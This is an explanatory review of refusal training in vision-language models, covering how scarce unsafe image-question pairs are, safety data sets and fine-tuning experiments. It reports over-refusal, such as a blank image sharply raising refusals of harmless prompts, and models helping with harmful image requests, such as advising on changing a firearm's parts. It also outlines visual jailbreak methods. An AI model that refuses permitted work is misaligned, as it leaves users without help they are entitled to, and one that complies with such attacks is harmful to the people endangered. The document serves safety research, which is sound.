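# Scarcity of unsafe image-text data and its effect on refusal training in vision-language models

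## What does a vision-language model have to learn in order to refuse?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers build VLMs into chat assistants, document readers and, increasingly, software agents and robots, and expect them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a weapon or for encouragement to self-harm. Refusal training is standard for text-only language models, but it is harder for VLMs because an image can supply the part of a request that makes it dangerous. An unsafe pair is an image and a question that together make a request the model should refuse, even if neither is harmful alone. VLMs learn from enormous numbers of ordinary image-text examples but few unsafe pairs, and researchers disagree about how far that shortage explains the models' weak refusal.

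### The three parts of a VLM

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, write the whole process as one formula:

y = LLM(P(M(z)), x)

Here z is the image and x is the text of the question. The encoder, M, turns the image into an embedding, a set of vectors that represent what the picture contains. The projector, P, maps the embedding into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model, LLM, processes the projected image and the question together and produces the answer, y.

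The language model receives the picture as vectors in its input, alongside the words of the question. Whatever it has learned about refusing written requests has to work on those vectors as well.

The parts differ greatly in size. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the usual encoder has about 400 million parameters and the largest language model has 235 billion, while the projector between them is a small two-layer network (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The 12-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, by contrast, has no separate image encoder. It cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and projects them straight into the language model's space with a single matrix multiplication (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

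### Where safety examples enter training

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order of training. Developers pretrain an image encoder, align the projector with an existing language model, tune all the parts on instructions, and finish with reinforcement learning. In the third step, called visual instruction tuning, a VLM learns from example conversations to answer questions about images. Some developers instead mix images into the language model's training from early on, which takes much more image-text data.

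Qwen3-VL illustrates how much data training can involve. Its developers first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens (a token is a fragment of a word or the visual equivalent), and then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Next, they used supervised fine-tuning on about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. They then trained the model to learn from a stronger one using text alone, and finally applied reinforcement learning.

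Safety examples can enter this sequence at two points. The language model may learn to refuse before developers attach an encoder to it, or developers may add unsafe image-text pairs during or after visual instruction tuning. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), VLMs typically inherit refusal from their language model and get little safety training with images, because unsafe image data is much harder to collect than unsafe text. A VLM can inherit refusal only if its language model has already learned it. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B was built from a base language model, according to *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), and base models have not yet had the training in which refusal usually appears. Any refusal in the finished VLM therefore had to come from later stages.

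The published recipe for Qwen3-VL addresses safety mainly through filtering. The developers discarded question-answer pairs that were off topic or could lead to harmful content. This removes bad answers from the training data without adding good refusals, and a data set with almost no refusals may teach compliance bias, a tendency to answer every question that comes with an image. The report describes no collection of unsafe pairs, but that is weak evidence that none was used, since companies often leave safety data out of technical reports. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also gives little detail about data, though it mentions safety measures during training. It reports minimal policy violations on image inputs at every model size, with few unjustified refusals and no external filter in place.

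Adding vision may also weaken a language model's existing refusals. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compared successive Gemma models by attack success rate (ASR), the share of unsafe test inputs that get an unsafe answer. ASR rose by 14.7 percentage points to 33.7% from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the first generation with vision, then fell to 12.3% in Gemma 4, which also takes images. The link to vision is a hypothesis, because outsiders cannot see what else changed in training between generations. Still, the Gemma 4 result shows that a model can gain vision without a lasting loss of safety.

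Safety fine-tuning is further training on examples that show which requests to refuse and which to answer. It comes in several forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an input together with a suitable answer, which for an unsafe pair is a refusal or a warning. Training makes that answer more probable, token by token.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model two answers to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.
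- Unlearning starts from the harmful answers and lowers the probability that the model will produce them. Developers usually train on harmless examples at the same time so that the model keeps its other abilities.

Developers often combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference optimisation. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), for instance, starts with SFT, then uses preference optimisation with a small SFT term.

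### Four places where harm can lie

When a request combines an image and a question, the harm can be in the image alone, the question alone, both, or only their combination. According to *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), the safety benchmark HoliSafe labels each request with three letters that mark the image, the text and the combination, in that order, as safe (S) or unsafe (U).

| Where the harm lies | Example | HoliSafe code |
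|---|---|---|
| Image only | A photograph of a firearm, with a question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" | USU |
| Question only | A photograph of a landscape, with a written request for help in robbing a bank | SUU |
| Both | A photograph of a bomb, with a question about using it to rob a bank | UUU |
| Combination only | The view from a high ledge, with a question about how to practise running here | SSU |

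The ledge example is adapted from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). If a user asks about practising running and the photograph shows a clean walkway, the model should simply answer. If the photograph shows the edge of a cliff, following the advice could kill the user, so the model should point out the danger. The photograph and the question are each unobjectionable alone, so a filter that checks them separately will pass both. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) includes a darker case, in which a request to encourage "exploring new worlds" accompanies a view down from a rooftop. Together, the image and the request suggest that the user is thinking of jumping.

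In such cases the right response is often a warning or an expression of concern, and a flat refusal may do little to help the person asking. Researchers generally count a suitable warning as safe behaviour.

Models from 2024 did badly at this. Zhou and colleagues gave eight of them the same questions paired with safe and unsafe scenes. In the chat tasks, GPT-4o handled 98.8% of the safe scenes correctly but only 19.8% of the unsafe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on unsafe scenes, at 43.5%. LLaVA 1.6, an open model, answered nearly everything, so it scored 99.1% on safe scenes and 1.7% on unsafe ones, an average close to random guessing.

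Newer models still respond safely much less often when the harm is in the image instead of the text. In a pilot experiment in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that 98.3% of responses were safe when the harmful cue was in the text, but only 53.3% were safe when it was in the image. They then read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, half with harm in the image and half with harm only in the combination of image and text. In 37% of these failures, the answer ignored the risky element of the image. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky element but helped anyway. For example, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice about changing its components. The sample was sorted by hand and comes from one fairly small model, but it suggests that failing to recognise risky content is the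 smaller part of the problem. The model also has to use what it recognises to decide whether to refuse.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a similar gap in two small recent models. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. When the researchers asked for a safety rating, both models rated the track scene riskier, and one of them, LFM2.5-VL-3B, correctly labelled it unsafe. When the researchers asked only the user's question, both models gave camera settings for the track scene and neither mentioned the track.

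### Visual jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input deliberately designed to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, and images give attackers more ways to build one. Typographic attacks put harmful text inside an image. Query-relevant image attacks move the harmful content from the question to a picture and word the question neutrally. Adversarial-noise attacks change an image's pixels in ways that look meaningless to a person but are optimised to make the model more likely to comply.

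Two benchmarks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, recur throughout this literature. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) describes FigStep as a test of typographic attacks and MM-SafetyBench as a test of query-relevant images. MM-SafetyBench is larger and broader. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios.

Papers disagree about which of the four placements these benchmarks test. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* classifies both as harmless text with a harmful image, whereas Zhou and colleagues list both among tests whose language is clearly unsafe. The disagreement matters because a model can pass from the text alone if the question reveals the harm. *VLSBench* (2024) documents this flaw, known as visual leakage.

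### What counts as robust refusal

D'Incà and colleagues define a perfectly safe model formally. Let g equal 1 when a response is a refusal and 0 when it is not. For a perfectly safe model, the average of g is 1 over all unsafe queries and 0 over all safe ones. Real models make errors on both kinds of query, so two error rates are needed. Attack success rate (ASR) measures failures on unsafe queries, while over-refusal measures how often a model refuses requests that are safe to answer. Robust refusal means a low ASR on unfamiliar unsafe inputs and low over-refusal.

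Neither rate is very informative without the other. Suppose three models each receive 100 unsafe and 100 safe inputs, and fully answer every input they do not refuse.

| Model | Unsafe inputs refused | Safe inputs refused | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 70 | 2% | 70% |
| B | 35 | 1 | 65% | 1% |
| C | 90 | 6 | 10% | 6% |

Model A has the lowest ASR but refuses seven in ten legitimate questions, while model B has the lowest over-refusal rate but helps with most of the harmful requests. Model C is the only one a developer could sensibly release, although it isn't the best on either measure.

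Some real models behave much like model A. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared how models responded to written requests with and without a blank white picture attached. Adding the picture raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%. Of the four commercially hosted models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such rise. On harmful prompts, the picture lowered ASR by 5 to 18 points. Judged by ASR alone, the models would seem to have become safer, but they had only become more likely to refuse when a picture was attached.

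Detecting this kind of error requires safe inputs that resemble unsafe ones. XSTest is the standard set for text. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that look dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, according to *SafeRI* (2026). Because the prompts are text only, a good score does not show that a model can tell a walkway from a ledge in an image.

A model can also have a low attack success rate (ASR) because it doesn't understand the prompts. *MSTS* (2025), a suite of 400 prompts whose full unsafe meaning emerges only from image and text together, found some VLMs to be "safe by accident" because they failed to understand even simple test prompts. Lu and colleagues saw the same thing in models that process video and warn that the danger may grow as comprehension improves.

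The scoring method also affects the reported percentages, so those from different papers are only roughly comparable. D'Incà and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it matches a stock phrase such as "I am sorry", which could miss a response that warns the runner away from the ledge without apologising. *ContraSafe-VL* uses one model to judge whether answers are harmless and another to identify refusals.

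The definition includes the word "unfamiliar" because a model can memorise what its safety examples look like. A common check is to train on one benchmark and test on another, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* does when it fits its detector on HoliSafe and evaluates it on MM-SafetyBench. A request can also be unfamiliar because of the form of output it asks for, even if the topic and kind of picture are familiar. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in the form of the output. One version asked for a written answer, and the other asked the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image. Across five VLMs, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marking version, depending on the type of harm, and safety instructions in the system prompt did not close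 the gap. They propose adding training examples that include refusals in the new output form, along with harmless requests to limit over-refusal.

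## How scarce are unsafe image-question pairs, and why?

The first public data set for safety fine-tuning of VLMs was small. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, released VLGuard, which has 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images for training. They gave each harmful image one question, with an answer explaining what was wrong with the image. Each safe image got two questions, one harmless and one harmful. This produced about 3,000 question-answer pairs, 2,000 of them unsafe. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 that many safety researchers have used, learned to follow instructions from about 665,000 examples. VLGuard has about 0.3% as many unsafe pairs.

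The share falls to about 0.17% if the earlier step of aligning the projector is included, based on the 1.2 million image-text pairs that Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) report as the model's training data in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*.

LLaVA-1.5's data contained a little unsafe material. Zong and colleagues checked it with a guard model, which labels inputs or answers as safe or unsafe. The guard model flagged 247 examples, roughly one in 2,700, and probably missed others. The flagged examples included sexual material, references to drug abuse and jailbreak prompts. Visual instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so this material was more likely to weaken refusal than to teach it.

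### Safety data sets up to 2026

Later data sets are much larger. Most of the sizes below come from a comparison in *SafeAtlas-VL* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built the largest of these data sets. If a data set is used for both training and testing, its size may include both portions.

| Data set | Size | What it contains | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | about 3,000 | Safe and unsafe questions with answers | Training, with a separate test set |
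| MMDS | 4,484 | Dialogues with labelled requests and answers | Training and test |
| LLaVAGuard | 4,940 | Labelled images without questions | Training and test |
| BeaverTails-V | 30,414 | Unsafe questions with graded and ranked answers | Training and test |
| ContraSafe-VL | 53,101 | Safe and unsafe questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer | Training |
| SPA-VL | 100,788 | Unsafe questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer | Training and test |
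| SafeAtlas-VL | 1,503,284 | Safety labels for images, questions and answers | Training, with a separate test set |
| MSTS | 400 | Unsafe prompts | Test only |
| VLSBench | 2,241 | Unsafe questions | Test only |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 | Unsafe questions | Test only |
| VLSU | 8,187 | Labelled images and questions | Test only |

By count, unsafe image-question pairs are much less scarce than they were in 2024. SPA-VL has about 50 times as many unsafe entries as VLGuard's training set. ContraSafe-VL has 28,676 unsafe queries, equal to about 2.4% of the 1.2 million examples that Qwen3-VL's developers used for supervised fine-tuning. A developer using only public data could now make unsafe pairs a noticeable part of supervised fine-tuning.

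These totals overstate the supply, though. Each entry in SafeAtlas-VL is a judgement, and one image can have several, so the 1.5 million entries cover only 746,895 images. Wang and colleagues designed it for training guard models, and deliberately included harmful answers that a VLM should learn to recognise but not to give. The data sets also overlap, since some of the images in ContraSafe-VL come from SPA-VL and another safety data set, SafeRLHF-V.

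Coverage of harm categories is also very uneven. Violence and physical harm account for 9,791 of ContraSafe-VL's unsafe queries, and illegal acts and regulated goods for another 7,161. Privacy has 689 and misinformation 539. Intellectual property, which includes plagiarism and copyright, has only 103, or about one for every 95 queries about violence and physical harm.

Pairs whose image and question are dangerous only in combination are scarcer than unsafe pairs in general. VLGuard's unsafe pairs were designed to have either a harmful image or a harmful question, so the dataset did not target cases like the runner on the cliff edge. ContraSafe-VL includes 10,115 unsafe queries whose text looks harmless and whose danger becomes clear only with the image, but these are only about a third of its unsafe data.

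### What a yield of 0.31% means

SafeAtlas-VL started from an enormous pool of images. Wang and colleagues gathered 211.4 million from the web, including 146.1 million taken directly from news outlets, social media, streaming services and literary material. Another 38.1 million came through search engines and 27.3 million from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added 26.8 million images made with image generators. The training set kept 746,895 of them:

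746,895 / (211,400,000 + 26,800,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31%

The 0.31% figure is the fraction left after a long series of selections. Most of those selections had little to do with how common unsafe images are, so we can't conclude that about three in every thousand images are unsafe.

Wang and colleagues first discarded exact duplicates and images that were blurred, too dark, too bright or the wrong size. They then compared images using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, and kept only the best of any with a similarity above 0.95. Next, they compared every remaining image with more than 8,480 written descriptions of risky subjects and scenes, and kept it only if its closest match scored above 0.3. When they labelled the images themselves, they kept only those on which two models agreed. Last, they sampled the remaining data by safety level, harm category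 and whether the label applied to an image, a question or an answer.

The true share of unsafe images could be higher or lower than the yield. Removing duplicates lowers the yield, since it leaves only one copy of an assault photograph that appears on a thousand websites. Balanced sampling can lower it further by dropping unsafe images from categories that are already full. However, the yield also counts images labelled safe, which raises it, as does the use of image generators, which produced more than a tenth of the original pool, mostly from prompts about risky scenes. A different similarity threshold could also have changed the yield without any change in the web. The resemblance to VLGuard's 0.3% is a coincidence, since that figure compares the sizes of two unrelated data sets.

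Wang and colleagues offer better evidence of scarcity when they explain why they generate images. They state that many harmful or rare scenarios appear too infrequently among web images for systematic coverage. This claim is about particular scenes, so the web could still contain a great many unsafe images overall. For example, it has many photographs of guns but may have very few of two particular cleaning products being mixed in a kitchen sink. A data set meant to cover 55 subcategories of harm needs examples of both.

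### Why each pair takes so much work

A photograph on the web comes with a caption at best. To turn it into an unsafe pair, someone has to add a question that a user might plausibly ask, check that the result is unsafe, and write a suitable answer. Almost any sensible question about the picture will do for an ordinary training example, but an unsafe pair can fail in several ways. If the question has nothing to do with the picture, the model can learn to ignore the picture. If the question gives away the harm, the pair has visual leakage. If the answer is a stock refusal where the user needed a warning, the model learns the wrong response.

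In *ContraSafe-VL*, for example, a request for help planning an event is harmless on its own but unsafe when paired with a photograph of an urban riot. To find such questions, the researchers had a large VLM judge each candidate without its image and then with it, and kept only those whose rating changed from safe to unsafe.

Refusal training in existing models can make it harder to produce refusal data for new ones. *ContraSafe-VL* uses open-weight models because proprietary ones may refuse to write unsafe questions or edit images to match. Wang and colleagues encountered the same problem.

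Researchers can save effort by using images that others have already sorted, but their datasets will then have the same gaps as those collections. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard from existing sets of privacy-sensitive photographs, hateful memes, political memes, harmful objects and bad advertisements. It covers four categories of harm and nine subcategories, compared with 15 and 55 in SafeAtlas-VL.

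Another difficulty is that a harmful request can be divided between a picture and a sentence in many ways. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that building data sets with harm spread across modalities takes a lot of human effort, and that the results often miss large parts of what an attacker could try. A rough calculation supports them. SafeAtlas-VL has 55 subcategories, and harm can lie in four places, which makes 220 kinds of unsafe pair. A set of 2,000 unsafe pairs, spread evenly, would have about nine of each kind, and those nine would have to cover every language, picture style and wording of the question, as well as unusual forms of output such as marking a point on the image.

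Each new type of input adds to the problem. With n types of input, the number of combinations of two or more is:

2ⁿ − n − 1

Text and images form one combination from which harm can emerge. Adding audio raises the number of combinations to four: text with images, text with audio, images with audio, and all three together. Adding video raises it to eleven. Chakraborty and colleagues also mention that developers are starting to connect motion sensors and brain scans to language models, and each of these inputs would need its own unsafe examples. The few data sets that cover more than two types of input are small. TriJail, which Mao and colleagues call the first benchmark for jailbreaks using text, speech and images, has 1,250 harmful sentences and 1,250 harmful speech samples, but only 150 harmful images.

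Chakraborty and colleagues use this argument to support training on text alone. It shows that no data set can cover every combination, but not that a model needs to see them all. If a model can learn from unsafe pairs about weapons to refuse unfamiliar ones about drugs, nine examples of each kind may be enough.

Checking the material also takes a lot of work, especially when people do it. *SafeAtlas-VL* relied on models for most of its labels, but human reviewers audited 4,500 images, questions and answers during construction and judged 94.3% of them correct. Closer human review can take more work still. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gave four newer models the same prompts as earlier ones and collected 34,848 human annotations for 2,904 responses, or 12 per response. Those annotations were for evaluating models, not building a training set, but deciding whether a training answer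 is safe requires much the same judgement.

### Why unsafe text is easier to come by

Most of these difficulties disappear when the request is only text. A person can write a harmful request in a few seconds, without having to find a picture and check that it fits the text, and a language model can then produce variations. Mao and colleagues describe SAP200, a set of 1,600 attack prompts that its creators built by combining manual work with automatic expansion by GPT-3.5.

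The clearest comparison of text and image data is in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the French developer Mistral trained a small guard model on about 54.1 million examples. Open text data sets supplied 45.2 million, and a language model produced another 4.4 million by rewriting safe texts as unsafe ones. The other 4.5 million included images, so text-only examples outnumbered them by about 11 to 1. The text categories were also more detailed, with 73 at the finest level compared with 14 for images.

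Calvi and colleagues say that image safety data is considerably harder to obtain at scale. Public collections of moderated images are fewer and smaller than text collections and cover fewer kinds of harm, and a language model cannot generate unsafe images as it can unsafe text. To get more examples from the images they had, the team varied the questions, producing about 2,000 phrasings. They also added large numbers of harmless images from image classification and object detection data sets. The 4.5 million examples therefore include many safe ones, and the gap in unsafe material may be wider than 11 to 1.

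Image generators can produce unsafe pictures in bulk, so the remark about language models does not apply to them. The 26.8 million generated images in the SafeAtlas-VL pool came from only about 1.1 million prompts. Generation makes it much easier to find a picture, but someone still has to check that the picture, question and answer belong together.

### What moderation, privacy and law remove

Some users send unsafe image-question pairs to VLMs, but moderation removes many of these conversations before researchers can see them. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) presents 230,000 conversations between users and VLMs from Chatbot Arena, a free website where people chat with models and compare their answers. The site scanned each uploaded picture for sexual content and child abuse material before the user received a reply, and ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent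 content. When users compared two anonymous models, it also checked the text and discarded responses involving a violation. Before release, the researchers removed content showing human faces or other identifying details.

The published conversations therefore cannot show how often people send unsafe pairs, though they probably contain some. Chou and colleagues did not moderate the text when users chatted directly with open-source models, and they left that material for others to study. A harmful question about an innocent-looking picture could have remained there, but a violent picture probably would not have. Anyone who trained on this data would be using a sample that underrepresents unsafe requests whose harm is in the image.

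The site's users also shaped the data. Many asked for help with mathematics, code, diagrams or homework, or wanted to know why a picture was funny. About 15% of the direct chats used a picture supplied by the site, such as a cartoon, chart, scanned document or painting. These are realistic uses of a VLM, but few would give it a reason to refuse.

Privacy rules make some unsafe examples harder to collect. A VLM may need to refuse requests to identify a stranger from a photograph, a risk Meta gave special attention when it trained a guard model for images, according to the model card for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. Realistic examples of such requests need pictures of recognisable people, which Chou and colleagues removed. Wang and colleagues also excluded images with identifiable faces, and any that their filters flagged as showing minors. These exclusions also reduce the number of harassment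 and stalking examples, which are hard to illustrate without a victim.

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so researchers cannot lawfully collect them to teach a model to refuse. They have to rely on detectors, text descriptions, or a model's ability to generalise from other material.

Ownership also limits which images can be collected. Wang and colleagues dropped images with visible watermarks or clear problems over ownership or reuse. News photographs are an obvious source of realistic pictures of violence, but news agencies usually own them, and many carry a watermark. The researchers also warn that automated filters cannot catch every problem in a collection this large, so its publishers could still face complaints after release.

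Finally, Wang and colleagues advise researchers to take precautions when they show harmful material to human annotators. These precautions take time and money, which gives data set builders another reason to let models do most of the labelling.

### What developers disclose

The counts so far cover only data that researchers have published or reported. The largest developers have far more data but disclose little about the part that concerns unsafe images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as diverse data sets that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI also tested the model on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and found it generally safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. Neither the description nor the test results show how many unsafe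 pairs the training data contained.

Two other system cards contain indirect clues. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among its sources of training data. It also uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content, which would tend to make unsafe images rarer in general training. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card describes a multimodal model that checks the text and images sent to OpenAI's image generator and the images it produces. OpenAI trained this model to reason about content policies, which probably required a substantial collection of sensitive images.

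Meta discloses more about its guard models. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, it paired images with prompts written by people, then had its own language models produce both safe and violating answers. For Llama Guard 4, it reused this data and added examples with several images, usually two to five. The model card for *llama-guard-4-12b* gives a ratio of roughly three text-only examples to one with images. That is far more balanced than Mistral's 11 to 1, but developers choose how to mix their data and can repeat scarce examples, so without totals the ratio is weak evidence of how many distinct unsafe pairs Meta had.

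Private traffic may make scarcity less severe for companies with popular products. Suppose only one image conversation in 10,000 contains an unsafe pair. A company that handles ten million image conversations a day would receive 1,000 unsafe pairs daily and match the size of VLGuard's training set in two days. OpenAI already draws on real use for testing, and its production benchmarks consist of conversations representative of difficult cases that its models had handled poorly. It does not say whether it turns users' unsafe image requests into training examples, so the advantage is plausible but unconfirmed.

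Logged user conversations would also solve only part of the problem. They contain pictures and realistic questions, but often lack good answers, particularly where the model failed. Privacy commitments limit which conversations a company may reuse, and the law on child abuse material applies to private collections too. The logs would quickly accumulate examples of common misuse, but dangerous scenes that few users photograph would remain almost as rare there as on the web.

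## Do models lack unsafe examples, or only practice at refusing?

A VLM might answer a dangerous question about a picture because it never learned to recognise the danger. Or it might recognise the danger and answer anyway, because nearly every image in its training data came with a question and a helpful answer. Developers need more unsafe image-text pairs if the model can't recognise the danger, but if it can, almost any examples of refusal might be enough, and those are easy to make.

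Two research groups tested these explanations on LLaVA-1.5 and similar models from 2023 and 2024. Those models are now far behind the best, but the disagreement still matters to anyone deciding what safety data to collect.

### Forgotten refusals and the VLGuard remedy

Zong and colleagues first examined whether visual instruction tuning damages refusals that a language model has already learned. They gave the same written requests, without images, to several VLMs and to the language models they were built on. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, uses Vicuna-7B. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the attack success rate (ASR) was 9.5% for Vicuna and 26.5% for LLaVA. LLaVA also answered 91.2% of the safe prompts that only sound dangerous, compared with 74% for Vicuna. Visual instruction tuning had made the model more willing to answer in general.

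They blamed forgetting of earlier safety training, made worse by harmful items in the instruction data. To measure the effect of those items, they removed the examples their guard model had flagged and retrained LLaVA. The attack success rate on the unsafe XSTest prompts fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 10% to 6.5%, close to the original language model's 5.5%. Harmful items therefore explain part of the damage, and more of it in the 13-billion-parameter version. Their contribution could be larger than these results show, since the guard model probably missed some.

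Their remedy was VLGuard, which they either combined with 5,000 ordinary examples to fine-tune a finished model or added to the data for visual instruction tuning. Both methods cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on FigStep from 90.4% to zero. Fine-tuning the finished model took less than an hour on two GPUs and reduced ASR on VLGuard's own test set from 72.6% to 0.2% for unsafe images and from 87.5% to 0.9% for unsafe questions about safe images.

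The model needed the ordinary examples to keep answering safe prompts. When trained on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 80.8% when the ordinary examples were included. The training gave only partial protection against an attack in which another language model keeps searching for a prompt that works. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 34% with fine-tuning afterwards and to 20% with VLGuard mixed in from the start.

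One result suggests that models learn more from VLGuard than the particular harms it covers. Training a model on 500 VLGuard images, with all the privacy examples removed, still reduced its attack success rate on unsafe privacy-related images to zero. The model may have generalised from other kinds of harm, or it may already have known about privacy and needed only to learn that it could refuse a question about an image.

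### Which parts of VLGuard matter?

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, argue for the latter explanation. They changed one feature of VLGuard at a time, then trained four models on each version, usually with 5,000 ordinary examples added. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Safety data | MM-SafetyBench ASR | FigStep ASR | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
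|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.37% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Full VLGuard | 0.18% | 0% | 77.2% |
| Harmless contrast questions removed | 0.18% | 0% | 76.8% |
| Images replaced with unrelated harmless ones | 0.18% | 0% | 79.2% |
| Detailed refusals replaced with one plain sentence | 0.12% | 0% | 70.8% |
| VLGuard without the ordinary examples | 0.05% | 0% | 52.0% |

The features that make VLGuard expensive to build had almost no effect on attack success rate. The proportion of refusals in the training data had a much clearer effect on over-refusal. Without the ordinary examples, refusals made up about two-thirds of the conversations, and the model refused nearly half of the safe prompts.

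The one large exception was LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the family, when it used Llama 3 as its language model. Training it with unrelated images left FigStep ASR at 38.4%, whereas training with the original VLGuard images brought it to zero. The model trained on unrelated images had an ASR of only 0.06% on MM-SafetyBench, so it had learned to refuse some attacks and not others. This is a single result, but one would expect the training images to matter for FigStep, because it puts the harmful request inside the picture.

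Replacing the images also left the harmful questions unchanged. A request for help making a fake ID is just as harmful beside an unrelated photograph. The experiment shows that models can learn to refuse by training on harmful text paired with irrelevant images, but it does not show whether they need harmful examples at all.

Plain refusals also made some models answer fewer safe prompts. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 77.2% to 70.8%. The Llama 3 model showed a similar drop, but the other two models barely changed. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers a possible explanation from text-only models. It separated the refusal sentence from the reasons that follow and found that the sentence itself contributes significantly to false refusals. Detailed answers may therefore help a model avoid over-refusal even if they do little to lower ASR.

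### Training on refusals of harmless medical questions

To remove harmful content entirely, Wang and colleagues taught models to refuse questions that they should have answered. The experiment had four steps:

1. They drew 2,000 random examples from LLaVA-Med, a collection of conversations about biomedical images, and kept one question from each.
2. They replaced the correct answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request".
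3. They mixed these examples with 5,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA-1.5's training data, whose answers they left alone.
4. They fine-tuned each model on the mixture.

For the refusal examples, training minimised this quantity:

L = −log p(r | x)

Here x is the image and question, and r is the refusal sentence. Lowering L makes the refusal more probable. The researchers left out the full stop and the end-of-answer marker, so the model did not learn to stop there and could go on to give a reason.

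| Model | MM-SafetyBench ASR before | After | FigStep ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.37% | 5.60% | 100% | 0.20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.80% | 1.79% | 99.80% | 0% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.51% | 3.57% | 99.60% | 3.20% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 99.88% | 2.61% | 100% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that visual instruction tuning had biased these models towards compliance, but that the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, an ability inherited from the language model. Training on examples of refusal counteracted the bias, and the models then used that ability to refuse harmful requests.

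Training on the medical refusals helped less with written requests. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on the unsafe XSTest prompts from 75.5% to 82%, while training on VLGuard raised it to 96.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the lack of new safety knowledge in their data. But their model still answered 90.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on VLGuard.

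Text-only models show a similar pattern. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten safety examples improved three reasoning models about as much as 1,000 did, and sometimes more. This is hard to explain if the examples have to teach the models what is dangerous. The models also answered safe XSTest prompts with stock refusals from their training data, so they had learned how to refuse more readily than when to refuse.

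### How much does the 28.57% argument prove?

Wang and colleagues support their conclusion with a simple calculation. Refusals made up this share of the fine-tuning data:

2,000 / (2,000 + 5,000) ≈ 28.57%

LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 5.60%, and its accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, rose slightly from 55.1% to 55.9%. If the model had only learned to refuse 28.57% of requests regardless of their content, it would have answered the other 71.43% of unsafe inputs, giving an ASR of about 70%, and its accuracy on ordinary visual questions would have dropped substantially. The model must have used something in the input to decide when to refuse.

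Some of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers suggest that it took the harmfulness of the request into account. When it was shown a picture captioned "chemical weapons" and asked how to make the product, it gave the trained refusal and then added that developing chemical weapons is illegal. None of the medical refusals included this kind of reason.

The model may also have learned to refuse inputs because they were unfamiliar. Medical scans and FigStep's pages of typed text look unlike most of LLaVA's ordinary training images, so a model could lower its ASR by refusing unfamiliar kinds of input without judging whether they are harmful. The VizWiz result counts against a simple version of this explanation, since those photographs were also new to the model. But the source of the refusals still seemed to matter. When the researchers attached refusals to examples from LLaVA's own training data, ASR fell less,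 and accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, dropped by around 15%.

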